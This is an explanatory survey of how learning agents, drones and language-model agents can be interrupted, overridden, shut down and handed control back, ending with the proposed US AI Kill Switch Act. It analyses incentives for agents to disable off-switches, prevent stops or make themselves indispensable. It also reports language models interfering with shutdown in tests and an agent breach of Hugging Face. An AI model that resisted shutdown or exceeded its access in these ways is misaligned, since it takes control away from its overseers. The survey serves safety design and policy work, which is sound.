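An agent can also learn from the commands that a person did not give. Jeon and colleagues point out that a robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by never moving, but a person who wanted that would have asked for it. Similarly, if an operator switches the robot off when they could have redirected it, this suggests that no simple correction would have been enough.

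### Learning the lesson without evading the supervisor

An agent can learn to avoid an early mistake only if the penalty for an intervention is passed back to the earlier actions that led to it. But the same process can teach it to evade the supervisor. For a car trained with RLIF, staying on course and disabling the takeover switch both have a value of 0 because no intervention follows either one, so the reward doesn't distinguish driving well from preventing the driver from intervening.

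RIFT's prior policy helps as long as the agent can do the task honestly without interventions, because the agent will tend to prefer doing so to tampering that the prior policy makes very unlikely. But if the supervisor stops every honest attempt, disabling the switch could be the only way to stay on the minimal-intervention face.

The agent may learn to avoid stops even without a penalty. Pronovost and colleagues set the intervention reward to 0 but treated each stop as the end of the episode. The agent still learned to avoid stops, and its success rate collapsed. RIFT prevents this by including the value of the next state in the learning target, as though the episode had continued.

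A designer can also keep the lesson from spreading to earlier steps. Teegavarapu and colleagues do this in Q-OIL, a method that adds a bonus for the supervisor's actions to the ordinary task reward. If a single critic learned from this bonus, it would also raise the value of the failures that had led the person to take over. Q-OIL therefore uses two critics. One learns only from the task reward, and the other has the target

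r + bonus + γ · (the first critic's value for the next state)

The bonus thus affects the step on which the person acted but not earlier ones. On real robot tasks, Q-OIL had success rates 10 to 50% higher than the other methods and required almost 30% less human effort. If a penalty were kept separate in the same way, it might not give the agent a reason to avoid its supervisor, but the agent then couldn't use it to learn that it should have steered differently five steps earlier.

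An agent can also use commands to learn what its reward function should be. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows that this too can go wrong if the agent pursues reward while it is still learning what to pursue. In the paper's example, a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends, and knows that the mother will say banker, which gives a reward of 10, and the father will say doctor, which gives a reward of 1. A child who maximises reward asks the mother. A robot could similarly arrange to work under its most lenient supervisor. In some cases, such an agent will even accept a guaranteed loss under every reward function it is considering to influence which one it learns.

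Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "uninfluenceable" if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent cannot change. If both parents are certain to agree, asking either one only reveals what the answer already was. A weaker condition, "unriggable", requires only that the agent cannot change the reward function it expects to learn on average, which is not enough. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays in chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. If it can swap the two reward functions before the toss, each remains equally likely, but the agent will now be rewarded for losing, which is much easier.

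*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the main theoretical argument that an agent can learn from being stopped and still have an incentive to keep its off switch. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its action and let a person decide. Suppose the action is worth 10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the person knows which. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Letting the person decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because the person stops the robot only when the action would be harmful. The robot gains 4 more by leaving the switch alone and letting the person decide than by acting at once.

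This reason disappears if the robot is certain about the reward and the person sometimes makes mistakes. For example, if the robot knows that the action is worth 10 and the person wrongly stops it 10% of the time, letting the person decide is worth only 9. The reason also disappears if the robot treats the person as an ordinary part of the environment, whose decisions are unrelated to the value of the action. As the robot learns from commands, it becomes more certain about the reward and gains less from allowing further commands.

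The argument also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption and find that a robot can then do best by sometimes avoiding shutdown, even if it shares the person's goal and the person is perfectly rational. Letting the robot and the person exchange a limited amount of information can make the robot defer less.

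In the most encouraging experiment, the agent learned its supervised tasks from preferences instead of rewards. Frye and Feige (2019), in *PARENTING*, trained it to predict which of two actions, or two clips of its behaviour, a supervisor would prefer. They used rewards only to teach it to navigate separate mazes, before and during this training. In unfamiliar situations, it asked before acting. In the Off-Switch gridworld, reward-maximising agents had learned to press a button that disabled interruptions. After asking 50 questions, this agent did not choose to press it in any of 100 trials. In the world with a forbidden short cut, it never took the short cut in 100 trials with the supervisor absent, though it ran into a wall in four.

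The agent gained nothing by evading supervision, because the supervised tasks gave it no reward and it received no feedback on them when unobserved. However, the supervisor was a program with perfect judgement that would never approve a clip in which the agent avoided an interruption. A human supervisor who did not know what the button did might prefer the clip in which the agent pressed it and reached the goal.

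## Returning control to the agent after a command

An override that prevents one collision can contribute to another a few seconds later. When the agent regains control, it starts from where another controller left it, a position it may rarely have been in during training. If the agent has a memory, that memory now includes observations from a period when its choices had no effect.

Some agents can resume control easily. Riedl and Harrison point out that a trained agent can carry on from whatever state it is in if its best action depends only on that state. According to Conrad and colleagues, the same goes for a drone's low-level stabilisation and short-range collision avoidance, because the controller can calculate a new command from current information. Longer flights with incomplete information are harder, because the drone has to remember things it can't currently observe.

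### A drone that needs its memory

Conrad and colleagues simulated a drone that has to reach a destination in a 20-by-20-metre square while avoiding ten other aircraft. It flies at 1.5 metres per second, and its policy chooses how sharply to turn every tenth of a second. The other aircraft fly at 0.5 metres per second and sometimes change direction at random. The drone detects at most three of them, within 8 metres, and its readings are noisy, often out of date and sometimes missing. It can observe the destination for 5 steps, then cannot observe it for the next 40.

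The policy is a recurrent neural network, which carries a hidden state from one step to the next as memory. A policy without memory succeeded only about 10% of the time with three other aircraft. The recurrent policy succeeded more than 75% of the time at every stage of training and progressed to ten other aircraft.

Five kinds of supervisor could take over. The last column gives the share of missions lost after overrides of 10 and 20 steps.

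| Supervisor | How it steers | What it represents | Missions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted | Simple rules, using the drone's own observations | An onboard safety system | 18–20%, then 23% |
| Oracular | Towards the goal at a safe distance, with perfect information | A ground-based safety system | Lowest of all |
| Maximum separation | Away from the nearest aircraft, ignoring the goal | A cautious remote pilot | About 18% |
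| Antagonistic | Away from the goal, towards the nearest aircraft | An attacker | 25%, then 30% |
| Hold heading | Straight on | A lost radio link | 18–20%, then 23% |

Orseau and Armstrong's interruption scheme has a function for starting an override but none for ending it. On each step, a separate random draw determines whether the agent obeys. With θ = 0.9, an order that lasts 20 steps takes effect without a gap only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Conrad and colleagues assume that overrides always take effect, and add a termination function ζ:

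P(supervisor k hands back control after ℓ steps, given the history H) = ζ_k(H, ℓ)

For an override that lasts exactly 20 steps, ζ is 0 until ℓ reaches 20 and then becomes 1. If the supervisor waits for traffic to clear, ζ depends on the history instead.

To measure the effect of an override, the researchers flew each scenario twice from the same starting conditions and with the same random seed, once with an override and once without. In the main tests, the override began at step 100 or 140. They counted a mission as lost if the flight with the override failed and the one without it succeeded. This measure can overstate the net harm because it doesn't subtract missions that an override rescued. But the researchers also excluded pairs with a collision during the override or in the 15 steps after it, so as not to blame the drone for a supervisor's mistakes, and so the figures leave out any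 handback that failed within a second and a half.

Long unbroken overrides led to the most lost missions. In a separate test, one 20-step override led to the loss of 48% of missions, two 10-step overrides to 37% and four 5-step overrides to about 30%. Three 10-step overrides led to the loss of only about 35%, although they totalled 30 steps.

### What happens to the memory

To test how much information the hidden state contained, Conrad and colleagues used a simple linear formula to predict facts about the flight from it. In uninterrupted flights, predictions of the drone's current position scored 0.80 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Predictions of its position 10 steps earlier, and of its distance to the nearest aircraft at that time, scored 0.72 to 0.84.

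Most scores were lower after an override. They fell more for facts about the past than for facts about the present, which the drone can partly recover from new observations. In the quarter of flights where scores fell least, 39% of missions were lost, compared with 54% in the quarter where they fell most. Larger drops were still associated with more lost missions after the researchers controlled for how far the override had moved the drone, its change in heading and its distance to the nearest aircraft.

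To separate the effect of memory from that of position, the researchers also copied the memory from an interrupted flight into the matching uninterrupted one, without moving the drone. This alone raised the collision rate by 4.6%. The distortion can persist because a distorted memory leads to different turns and therefore different observations, which change the memory again. When the researchers gave both copies of the drone identical observations, the difference between their memories faded much faster than in real flights.

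Erasing the drone's memory when it regained control made collisions more common, because this also erased useful information about the traffic. Freezing or hiding its observations during the override did not reliably help.

### Three memory designs

Conrad and colleagues instead gave the network two extra inputs: the action it had chosen on the previous step, and a flag showing whether a supervisor had replaced that action. They tried three ways of using these inputs:

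- The dual-feature design processes flight data and override data separately, then feeds both into one memory.
- The dual-memory design keeps a memory for each and combines them only when it chooses an action.
- The gated design uses the override data to adjust the flight data before they enter the memory.

The gated design adjusts each feature of the flight data by the formula

new feature = α · old feature + δ

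where the network learns how α and δ should depend on the override data. If α were 0.2 and δ were 0 during an override, for example, the feature would enter the memory at a fifth of its usual size.

All the policies, including the standard one, trained with overrides in up to half of their episodes. At best, the new designs reduced collisions after handback by 74% and lost missions by 69%, and they performed no worse in uninterrupted flight.

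| Test | Standard memory | New designs |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions after handback, preset overrides | 15% | 4–6% |
| Missions lost, preset overrides | 23% | 7–14% |
| Missions lost, overrides more likely as aircraft get closer | 47% | 24–38% |
| Missions lost, human operator | 65% | 21–25% |

The dual-feature design, one of the two best, is close to a standard network with the flag added, so much of the improvement probably comes from the flag itself. The dual-memory design did less well. When the supervisor always stepped in as soon as another aircraft came too close, the dual-memory design lost about 47% of missions, hardly better than the standard memory, while the dual-feature design lost about 24%.

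The simulation has only one learning drone, which flies at constant speed in a flat square, and the other aircraft don't react to it. So the simulation can't show what happens when several learning drones meet and supervisors override some of them. The human test had one operator and 40 flights per design. Conrad and colleagues also say the results need checking with more training runs.

### Deciding that a command has ended

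The traditional Simplex architecture is a design for safety-critical control in which a verified backup controller takes over when the main controller is about to do something dangerous, then stays in control permanently. This avoids the problem of handing control back, but may leave the task unfinished. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a test for returning control to a learned controller.

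Handing back control should require more than the end of the situation that triggered the takeover. Suppose a supervisor takes over a drone whenever another aircraft comes within 2 metres and hands back control as soon as the distance exceeds 2 metres. The drone may turn straight back towards the other aircraft, and control could switch back and forth many times. In one of their tests, Conrad and colleagues avoid this by handing back control only when every other aircraft is more than 3 metres away, or after 60 steps at most.

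Phan and colleagues propose two tests for when to return control to the learned controller. One requires the system to be a certain distance from the point at which the backup would take over. The other simulates the learned controller for a number of steps and returns control only if it wouldn't trigger another takeover during those steps. Safety doesn't depend on choosing the number of steps well, because the backup can always take over again. But if a human operator ends an override and then leaves, there may be no backup to step in if control was returned too early.

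Their method assumes that the controllers have access to the full state of the system. For a drone like the one above, a simulation that starts with a fresh memory could make a policy look safe even though its actual memory will cause it to act unsafely. The simulation should therefore start from the memory the drone will have at handback.

A controller that made a dangerous choice could make it again. While the backup is in charge, Phan and colleagues keep checking what the learned controller would do, simulate the result for one step and penalise dangerous choices. They don't train it on the backup's actions. In a pendulum test, controllers trained on the backup's corrections still made a dangerous choice in every one of 1,000 runs, while controllers trained with penalties made none.

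Handback can also be provisional. In *ROSE-Drive* (2026), a system for autonomous driving, a driving task holds the control channels it needs and can return them one at a time. During a trial, the learned model provides the control but the task keeps ownership of the channels, so the task can take over again if the trial fails.

The condition for the next stop may also need to change when control returns to the agent. In *Tripwire*, Chen, Yang and Gan (2026) use a slow reasoning model to supervise a fast robot policy. The model sets a condition that halts the policy, such as a person coming within 0.3 metres. In one example, the model moved the robot out of the way of a person who was mopping, then set a new condition based on where the person now stood. This condition later stopped the robot at a spot the person had just left, so the model rewrote it to trigger when a person was close to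 the robot or reaching towards it. Letting the model rewrite the condition is useful for avoiding bystanders, but it would be a poor way to restrain the model itself, which could loosen its own limits.

A handover to a person can fail too, for example because the person is not paying attention. In that case, *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) requires the robot to stay in a safe state and alert the operator. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that the robot needs a safe way to wait if the handover could take longer than its safety margin allows. If a car will reach an obstacle in three seconds and its driver needs five to take over, the car has to slow down or stop by itself.

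### Picking up the task again

*Physical AI* distinguishes between removing an immediate danger, restoring the conditions for the task and continuing the task. Suppose an operator stops a robot that is carrying a glass, and the glass breaks. The robot is safe once it stands still, but it can't continue until it has another glass. Even if it saved its plan, it needs fresh observations before it can use the plan again. A record of past progress is not always enough either, since *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) found that tool-using agents sometimes repeat a step that their records show as complete.

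Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a test of this for simulated robots that navigate through buildings, described in *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption*. A robot works through a list of destinations, receives a more urgent task, completes it and returns to its list from wherever it has ended up. Overall success rates can hide problems with resumption. On one dataset, their method reached 51.7% of all destinations and an older method reached 49.6%, but for the first destination after an interruption, their method's success rate was 49.0% and the older method's was 56.1%.

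The test is easier than many real handbacks because the robot always finishes its current step before it switches tasks. It also receives its next instruction again when it resumes, so it doesn't have to remember what it was doing.

### Preparing for a scheduled pause

An agent can finish a step before an interruption only if the interruption can wait or the agent knows about it in advance. A nightly stop at 2 a.m., which Orseau and Armstrong left as an unsolved problem, is an example of an interruption known in advance.

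The robot should prepare for the stop without resisting it, but the usual methods achieve only one of the two. As *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains, an agent that ignores interruptions has no reason to prepare for them, while one that takes them into account may also try to prevent them. Suppose that, shortly before 2 a.m., a robot holding a box has three options:

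| Option | Value if no stop comes | Value if the stop comes |
|---|---|---|
| Start another delivery | 10 | −20 |
| Put the box down first | 8 | 0 |
| Try to prevent the stop, then deliver | 9 | −20 |

A robot that does not account for the stop compares 10, 8 and 9, and starts the delivery. If the robot expects the stop and knows it can prevent it, it compares −20, 0 and 9, and prevents the stop.

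Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, analyse a method called causal indifference, which Taylor proposed in 2016. The agent maximises

E[normal reward | do(no stop)] + E[shutdown reward | do(stop)]

Here "do" means that the calculation fixes whether the stop command comes, regardless of the agent's actions, so trying to prevent the command can't improve either term. The three options are now worth −10, 8 and −11, so the robot puts the box down.

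The post *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* weights the first term by q and the second by 1 − q. The robot in the example puts the box down as long as q is below about 0.91. If q is very close to 1, the method becomes a form of utility indifference and the robot stops preparing.

The post also describes two flaws. The agent plans as though the stop had nothing to do with what people intend, so it will accept bad bets about when they will press the button. It also plans for the button failing and people trying to stop it by other means, which gives it a reason to block those attempts. The first flaw seems less serious for a fixed nightly pause, since the clock determines when it happens, but the second still applies.

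Carey and Everitt point out that an agent can also avoid being stopped by making itself indispensable. For example, nobody will want to switch off a robot that is holding up a heavy shelf. Carey and Everitt therefore require an agent to be "cautious", meaning that stopping it must not leave people worse off, on average, than a neutral baseline. Checking this exactly requires knowing what people value, though designers could approximate it by favouring actions with small or reversible effects.

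The analysis covers a single shutdown, not a pause after which the agent regains control. A robot that stops for an hour should also leave its work in a state from which it can continue afterward.

A simpler solution may be enough if the agent can't affect the schedule. The designers can give the robot a clock and treat the pause as part of its environment, while still recording unplanned overrides as the robot's own actions. Without the third option, a robot that expects the stop compares −20 with 0 and puts the box down. But if it later discovers it can reset the clock, it will have a reason to do so.

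## The three commands in agents built on language models

A language model produces text, and developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a command line, an email account or a payment service. The model writes a tool call, a short piece of text that names a tool and gives its inputs. A program called the harness reads the call, runs the tool and adds the result to the context, which is the text the model reads before it writes again. The context corresponds to the state in reinforcement learning, and the tool call corresponds to the chosen action. No call takes effect until the harness runs it, so the harness is a natural place for the command layer.

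Suppose a company asks an agent built on a language model to free up space on a server. The agent finds a large folder called "old", which contains the only backups of the customer database, and writes a call to delete the folder.

### Three ways to stop a deletion

With an override, the harness runs a different call from the one the agent wrote. It could move the folder to cheaper storage, or change the delete call's input so that it removes only temporary files. The 2026 Singapore Consensus describes software from the company LangChain that lets a reviewer approve, edit or reject each call. Editing a call is an override, while rejecting one is closer to a safe-action command, because the agent then chooses again from the remaining calls.

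The harness also needs a rule for what the context shows after a supervisor replaces a call. If the context shows the delete call followed by a message that the folder has moved, the agent may take this for a fault and try again. If it shows the replacement as the agent's own call, the agent can continue smoothly, but it may tell the company that it decided to archive the folder. A plain note that a supervisor changed the call avoids both problems. The note serves the same purpose as the override flag that helped Conrad and colleagues' drones, though it also gives the agent information about its supervisor.

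A safe-action command rules out deleting the backup folder and leaves the rest of the job to the agent. The simplest version removes the delete tool. This doesn't help much if the agent also has a command line, where it can delete a file, overwrite it with an empty one, or write a short program that does either. A designer can check all four or five actions in a grid world but can't list every piece of text that would destroy a folder. It is safer to restrict the agent's account so that the operating system blocks any change to the backups.

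An emergency command halts the agent. The operator has to end the model's process and any other processes the agent started, because a deletion script or a second agent given the job can keep running after the model stops. The operator also has to revoke the agent's passwords and access keys. As with industrial robots, an abrupt halt can itself do damage. If the agent is halfway through moving a database, stopping it may leave both copies unusable, so a good stop routine completes or undoes the current operation if there is time.

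### What carries over from the earlier theory

The action-selection function applies without changes. If the harness discards every delete call and lets the agent sample again, the agent's other options, such as archiving the folder or asking the user, keep their relative probabilities, as they did for the robot at the junction. This holds only if the context stays the same. If the harness removes the delete tool from the list in the context or adds an error message, the model's input changes, and archiving can become more or less likely relative to asking.

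Orseau and Armstrong's guarantees about learning apply less well to language-model agents, because developers usually train these agents with policy-gradient methods, under which an agent can learn to avoid interruptions that reduce its reward.

Most agents built on language models do not learn while they are in use. A command to a deployed agent changes its context but not its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so interrupting it in one run does not make it more likely to resist in a fresh run. An interruption could still have that effect if the agent keeps notes that it reads in later runs, or if developers train the next version on records of this one.

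*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) notes that some developers already reuse human corrections as demonstrations for further training. Many of these corrections may have nothing to do with danger. The models in that study asked needless questions on 82% to 93% of unambiguous requests, such as which draft the user meant when the context made it clear. Answering such a question is also an intervention, so developers who want to learn about safety from the records have to separate these answers from interventions that concern danger.

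A language-model agent can also learn about its own interruption from text. A table of Q-values reflects a stop button only if the button affects the data, but a language model's training text may describe shutdown, and on a server the model may come across the harness's settings or an operator's message. Recording a forced action as the agent's own doesn't hide the command from an agent that can find it in a log file. Utility indifference is also hard to apply to language models, because they have no explicit utility function for designers to correct. In tests, language models have usually accepted shutdown, but some have interfered with it, sometimes even when instructed to allow it.

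### Text the model did not write

The record of a training run mixes text from two sources. The model writes its reasoning and its tool calls, and the harness inserts the results. Models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and training adjusts the probability of each token. *Selective Rollout* (2026) gives the loss, the quantity that training reduces, in a form that amounts to this:

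loss = −A · Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens), summed over the tokens the model wrote

A is the advantage, calculated here for the whole run. If A is positive, training makes every token in the sum more likely. The sum leaves out tokens that came from tools because including them would train the model on text it did not generate, and unexpected tool output would cause sudden large updates.

Developers leave these tokens out with a mask, a list with a 1 for each token the model wrote and a 0 for every other token. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends building the mask piece by piece during the run and having the program check that the mask is as long as the run and contains at least one 1. The masked text stays in the context, as *ReToolSQL* (2026) explains for a model that queries databases. In the deletion example, the model can read that a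 folder contains backups and respond, but it gets no credit or blame for the wording of the folder listing.

These papers deal with tool results, but the same reasoning covers a call that a supervisor wrote. Suppose that during training a supervisor replaces the agent's delete call with an archive call, and the run earns a high reward. The archive call gets a 0 because the model didn't write it. The model did write the delete call, so it would get a 1 under the usual rule, and the high reward would make deleting backups more likely, although the reward came from archiving them. The delete call should therefore get a 0 as well, just as Conrad and colleagues gave the drone's chosen action neither credit nor blame while a supervisor was in control.

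Masking does not make the agent indifferent to commands, because a command can still change the reward for the whole run. In GRPO, a common policy-gradient method, the model attempts the same task several times. In the simplest version, A is an attempt's reward minus the group's average. Suppose two of four attempts succeed and earn 1, one fails and earns 0, and a supervisor halts the fourth, which also earns 0. The average is 0.5, so A is −0.5 for the halted attempt, and training makes everything the model wrote in it less likely, which might include a message asking the supervisor for permission. Dropping halted attempts removes this penalty, but if supervisors mostly halt attempts that are going badly, it also removes bad behaviour from the data, as in the gamble example for overrides.

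Sometimes the developer wants the model to learn from the replacement. *InT* (2026) describes a way to do this for reasoning problems. The model compares its failed attempt with a reference solution, finds the first wrong step and writes a better one. Developers then train it to reproduce its own steps before the error, followed by the new step. Also training it on the rest of a successful solution cut the number of different problems it solved by nearly half.

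In *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026), a second model corrects the agent during a training task. It rewrites the faulty step with as few changes as possible, in the agent's style, using only what the agent's context supports. A verifier then checks that the new step is a plausible continuation and does not leak information from the answer key.

As with robots, the right approach depends on why the supervisor stepped in. Masking is appropriate if the supervisor stopped all deletions during an audit, but the agent should learn from the correction if the supervisor stepped in because the folder contained backups.

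### Controls outside the agent's reach

Interruptibility is one of ten principles for managing agents in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The Consensus calls for controls outside the agent's reasoning loop. It makes developers responsible for building the mechanisms, the organisation that uses the agent for deciding when to intervene, and whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs for reversing its effects where necessary.

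Its examples include a Singapore government case study, which recommends running kill switches on a separate control system, and Huawei's rules for the HarmonyOS operating system, which forbid agents to disable the back key or the functions that end a process. Similarly, a read-only restriction on the server's backups gives little protection if the agent's account has administrator rights and can remove it.

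*Harnessing Embodied Agents* combines such controls in one layer between an agent and a robot, and much the same design could work for software. The agent only proposes actions. Before execution, a policy check can allow a proposal, modify it, deny it or escalate it to a person. During execution, a monitor can trigger a pause, a stop, a rollback or a handover to a person. The person's role depends on which of the design's five authority modes is active:

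| Authority mode | In the deletion example |
|---|---|
| Approval-required | A person confirms every deletion in advance |
| Approval-on-escalation | The agent deletes temporary files freely, but a person has to confirm the deletion of backups |
| Interrupt-enabled | The agent starts deleting, and a person can pause or stop it at any time |
| Takeover-enabled | A person can take over the command line and finish the job |
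| Review-only | A person reads the record after the folder is gone |

In simulation, the layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. No request bypassed the checks, so the remaining 3.8% apparently passed them. When conditions changed during execution, unsafe actions continued in 22.2% of cases, compared with 100% without the layer. Methods that only check actions in advance blocked unauthorised actions equally well but detected no violations during execution.

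The monitor detected 61.3% of such violations, but this figure mostly reflects the simulation's settings. The designers set the monitor's detection rate at 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% in four equally common environments, for an average of 60%. The test therefore can't show how often a real monitor would notice that an agent was deleting the wrong folder.

The approval modes also depend on people paying attention. The Singapore Consensus warns of approval fatigue, in which users get so used to confirmation requests that they approve them without looking. It also cites research by the AI company Anthropic suggesting that experienced users let more actions through automatically but interrupt their agents more often. An interruption would come too late to stop a deletion that takes a fraction of a second.

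### A controller that returns control

Automatic supervisors avoid the problem of human fatigue, but they can intervene too often. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a controller called SURE-Act to supervise agents in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for testing tool use. At each turn, the controller picks one of four kinds of action: asking the user, searching for information, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one. The agent must then write a question or tool call of that kind. This is a safe-action command with a very small set of permitted actions. For example, if the controller picked "search" just before an agent deleted a folder, the agent could look for backups first.

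Ordinary records show only what happened after the action the agent took. To compare the alternatives, the researchers copied the simulation at 1,036 decision points, tried each available kind of action in a separate copy, and then let the agent finish the task by itself. They scored the 3,115 outcomes as follows:

score = success − λ · (interaction cost) − η · (critical error)

A critical error is an irreversible action taken without the required authorisation. The weights λ and η determine how much costs and errors count. The controller learned to predict these outcomes and rank the available actions. The agent did not learn during this process.

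When the controller picks the same kind of action three times in a row, it does not carry out the third choice and returns control to the agent for the rest of the task. Liu and colleagues introduced this rule because their data show the effects of a single intervention, not a long series of them.

With the rule, SURE-Act raised the ToolSandbox score of an agent with 8 billion parameters by 0.034, on a scale from 0 to 1. On 89 new families of tasks, the gains were 0.058 for an agent with 4 billion parameters, 0.022 for one with 8 billion and 0.025 for one with 14 billion. Without the rule, the controller intervened at 93% of decision points instead of 23%, and the 8-billion-parameter agent scored 0.071 lower than it did with no controller at all. A separate test varied the number of identical choices that trigger the handback:

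| Identical choices before handback | Share of decision points with an intervention, new tasks | Change in score, original tasks | Change in score, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | +0.038 | +0.036 |
| 3 | 20% | +0.036 | +0.023 |
| 4 | 32% | +0.035 | +0.004 |
| 5 | 42% | +0.012 | −0.007 |

The gains are small and uncertain. For the two smaller agents, the confidence intervals across new task families include zero. Liu and colleagues also couldn't establish that the trained controller did better than a fixed schedule that intervened about as often. Critical errors became more common in every evaluation where they were reported, so Liu and colleagues describe the result as being about competence rather than safety.

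The handback rule would work poorly for a safety supervisor. Suppose the controller picks "search" three times in a row because the agent would otherwise delete the backups. The rule would then return control for good while the agent is still a danger to them. One of the tests proposed by Phan and colleagues fits this case better because it simulates the agent's next steps before returning control.

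### Actions already sent to other systems

If the backups are in cloud storage, the agent deletes them by sending a request to the cloud provider, whose computers carry it out. Halting the agent does not cancel requests it has already sent. An agent that sends ten requests per second will have sent 300 if it is halted after half a minute.

Huxiu's *AI Kill Switch 法案* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, distinguishes between stopping the model's output, cutting off access to the model and stopping commands that have already gone out. Its examples of the last are cloud deletions, a payment request that has reached a bank and code that has entered a deployment process.

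Stopping or reversing such actions usually requires support from the receiving system, which its operators have to set up in advance. A cloud provider can hold deletions for a few days, and a bank can delay large transfers to new recipients. The Singapore Consensus mentions a Google Cloud proposal for "undo stacks", which bundle an agent's actions so that they can be reversed together. None of these measures can recall an email that someone has already read.

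Shutdown becomes more complicated when a model runs as a service for many customers. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes mechanisms at several levels, from the hardware that runs a model to the software and networks through which it acts. Each level has its own "intervention owner", who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. In the deletion example, the company can end the agent's process, the model's provider can refuse the agent's requests, and the cloud provider can lock the storage account, but probably none of them can do all three.

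The measures at each level can be narrow or broad. An operator can block one network address or many, and disconnect a single chip or a whole data centre. Broader measures disrupt more people uninvolved in the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues list options for responding to a malicious user of a commercial model, such as filtering the user's address or restricting access to the model. Stopping an agent that has escaped from a contained environment without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures at once, which takes more coordination. Before giving the order, the person responsible has to find out where the incident comes from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, and who controls that measure. They also need a way to check that it worked.

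### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced as H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026, would make some of these mechanisms compulsory. It is not law. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced it with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. In late November the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

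The bill covers AI systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Within 90 days of enactment, the Department of Homeland Security would have to issue rules requiring these companies to maintain the ability to:

- stop the model from running
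- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk
- shut the system down

The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system down, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving dependent operations to a backup. Disabling a capability is a safe-action command, and moving to a backup resembles a fixed routine that brings a machine to a safe state. None of the listed measures is an override, because they restrict or stop a system but don't specify which actions it takes.

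The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power to slow or shut down systems that can cause catastrophic harm. The text of the bill is narrower, since the department must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. One such incident is unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The commentary on Huxiu warns that a kill switch that can be used only after such losses can't prevent a disaster. But the definition also includes interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and the pursuit of unintended goals, none of which has to cause damage to qualify.

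A company that received an order would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating data, and confirm that it had complied. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Penalties could reach $20 million per day for violating the emergency provisions and $2 million per day for other violations.

The bill does not count incidents during structured testing, which might exclude a prominent recent case. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside an internal test and involved an unreleased model. The sponsors cited the breach when they announced the bill, but Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) notes that their draft dates from July 13, three days before Hugging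 Face made the breach public. One could argue that an agent that breaks out is no longer in a test, because the bill defines red-teaming (adversarial testing) as taking place in a controlled environment. However, the bill does not define "other structured testing".

All four required abilities concern the model or access to it. If an agent had already sent the request to delete the backups, the developer could shut the model down within seconds and comply fully with the order, but the customer would still lose the data unless the cloud provider held the request back.
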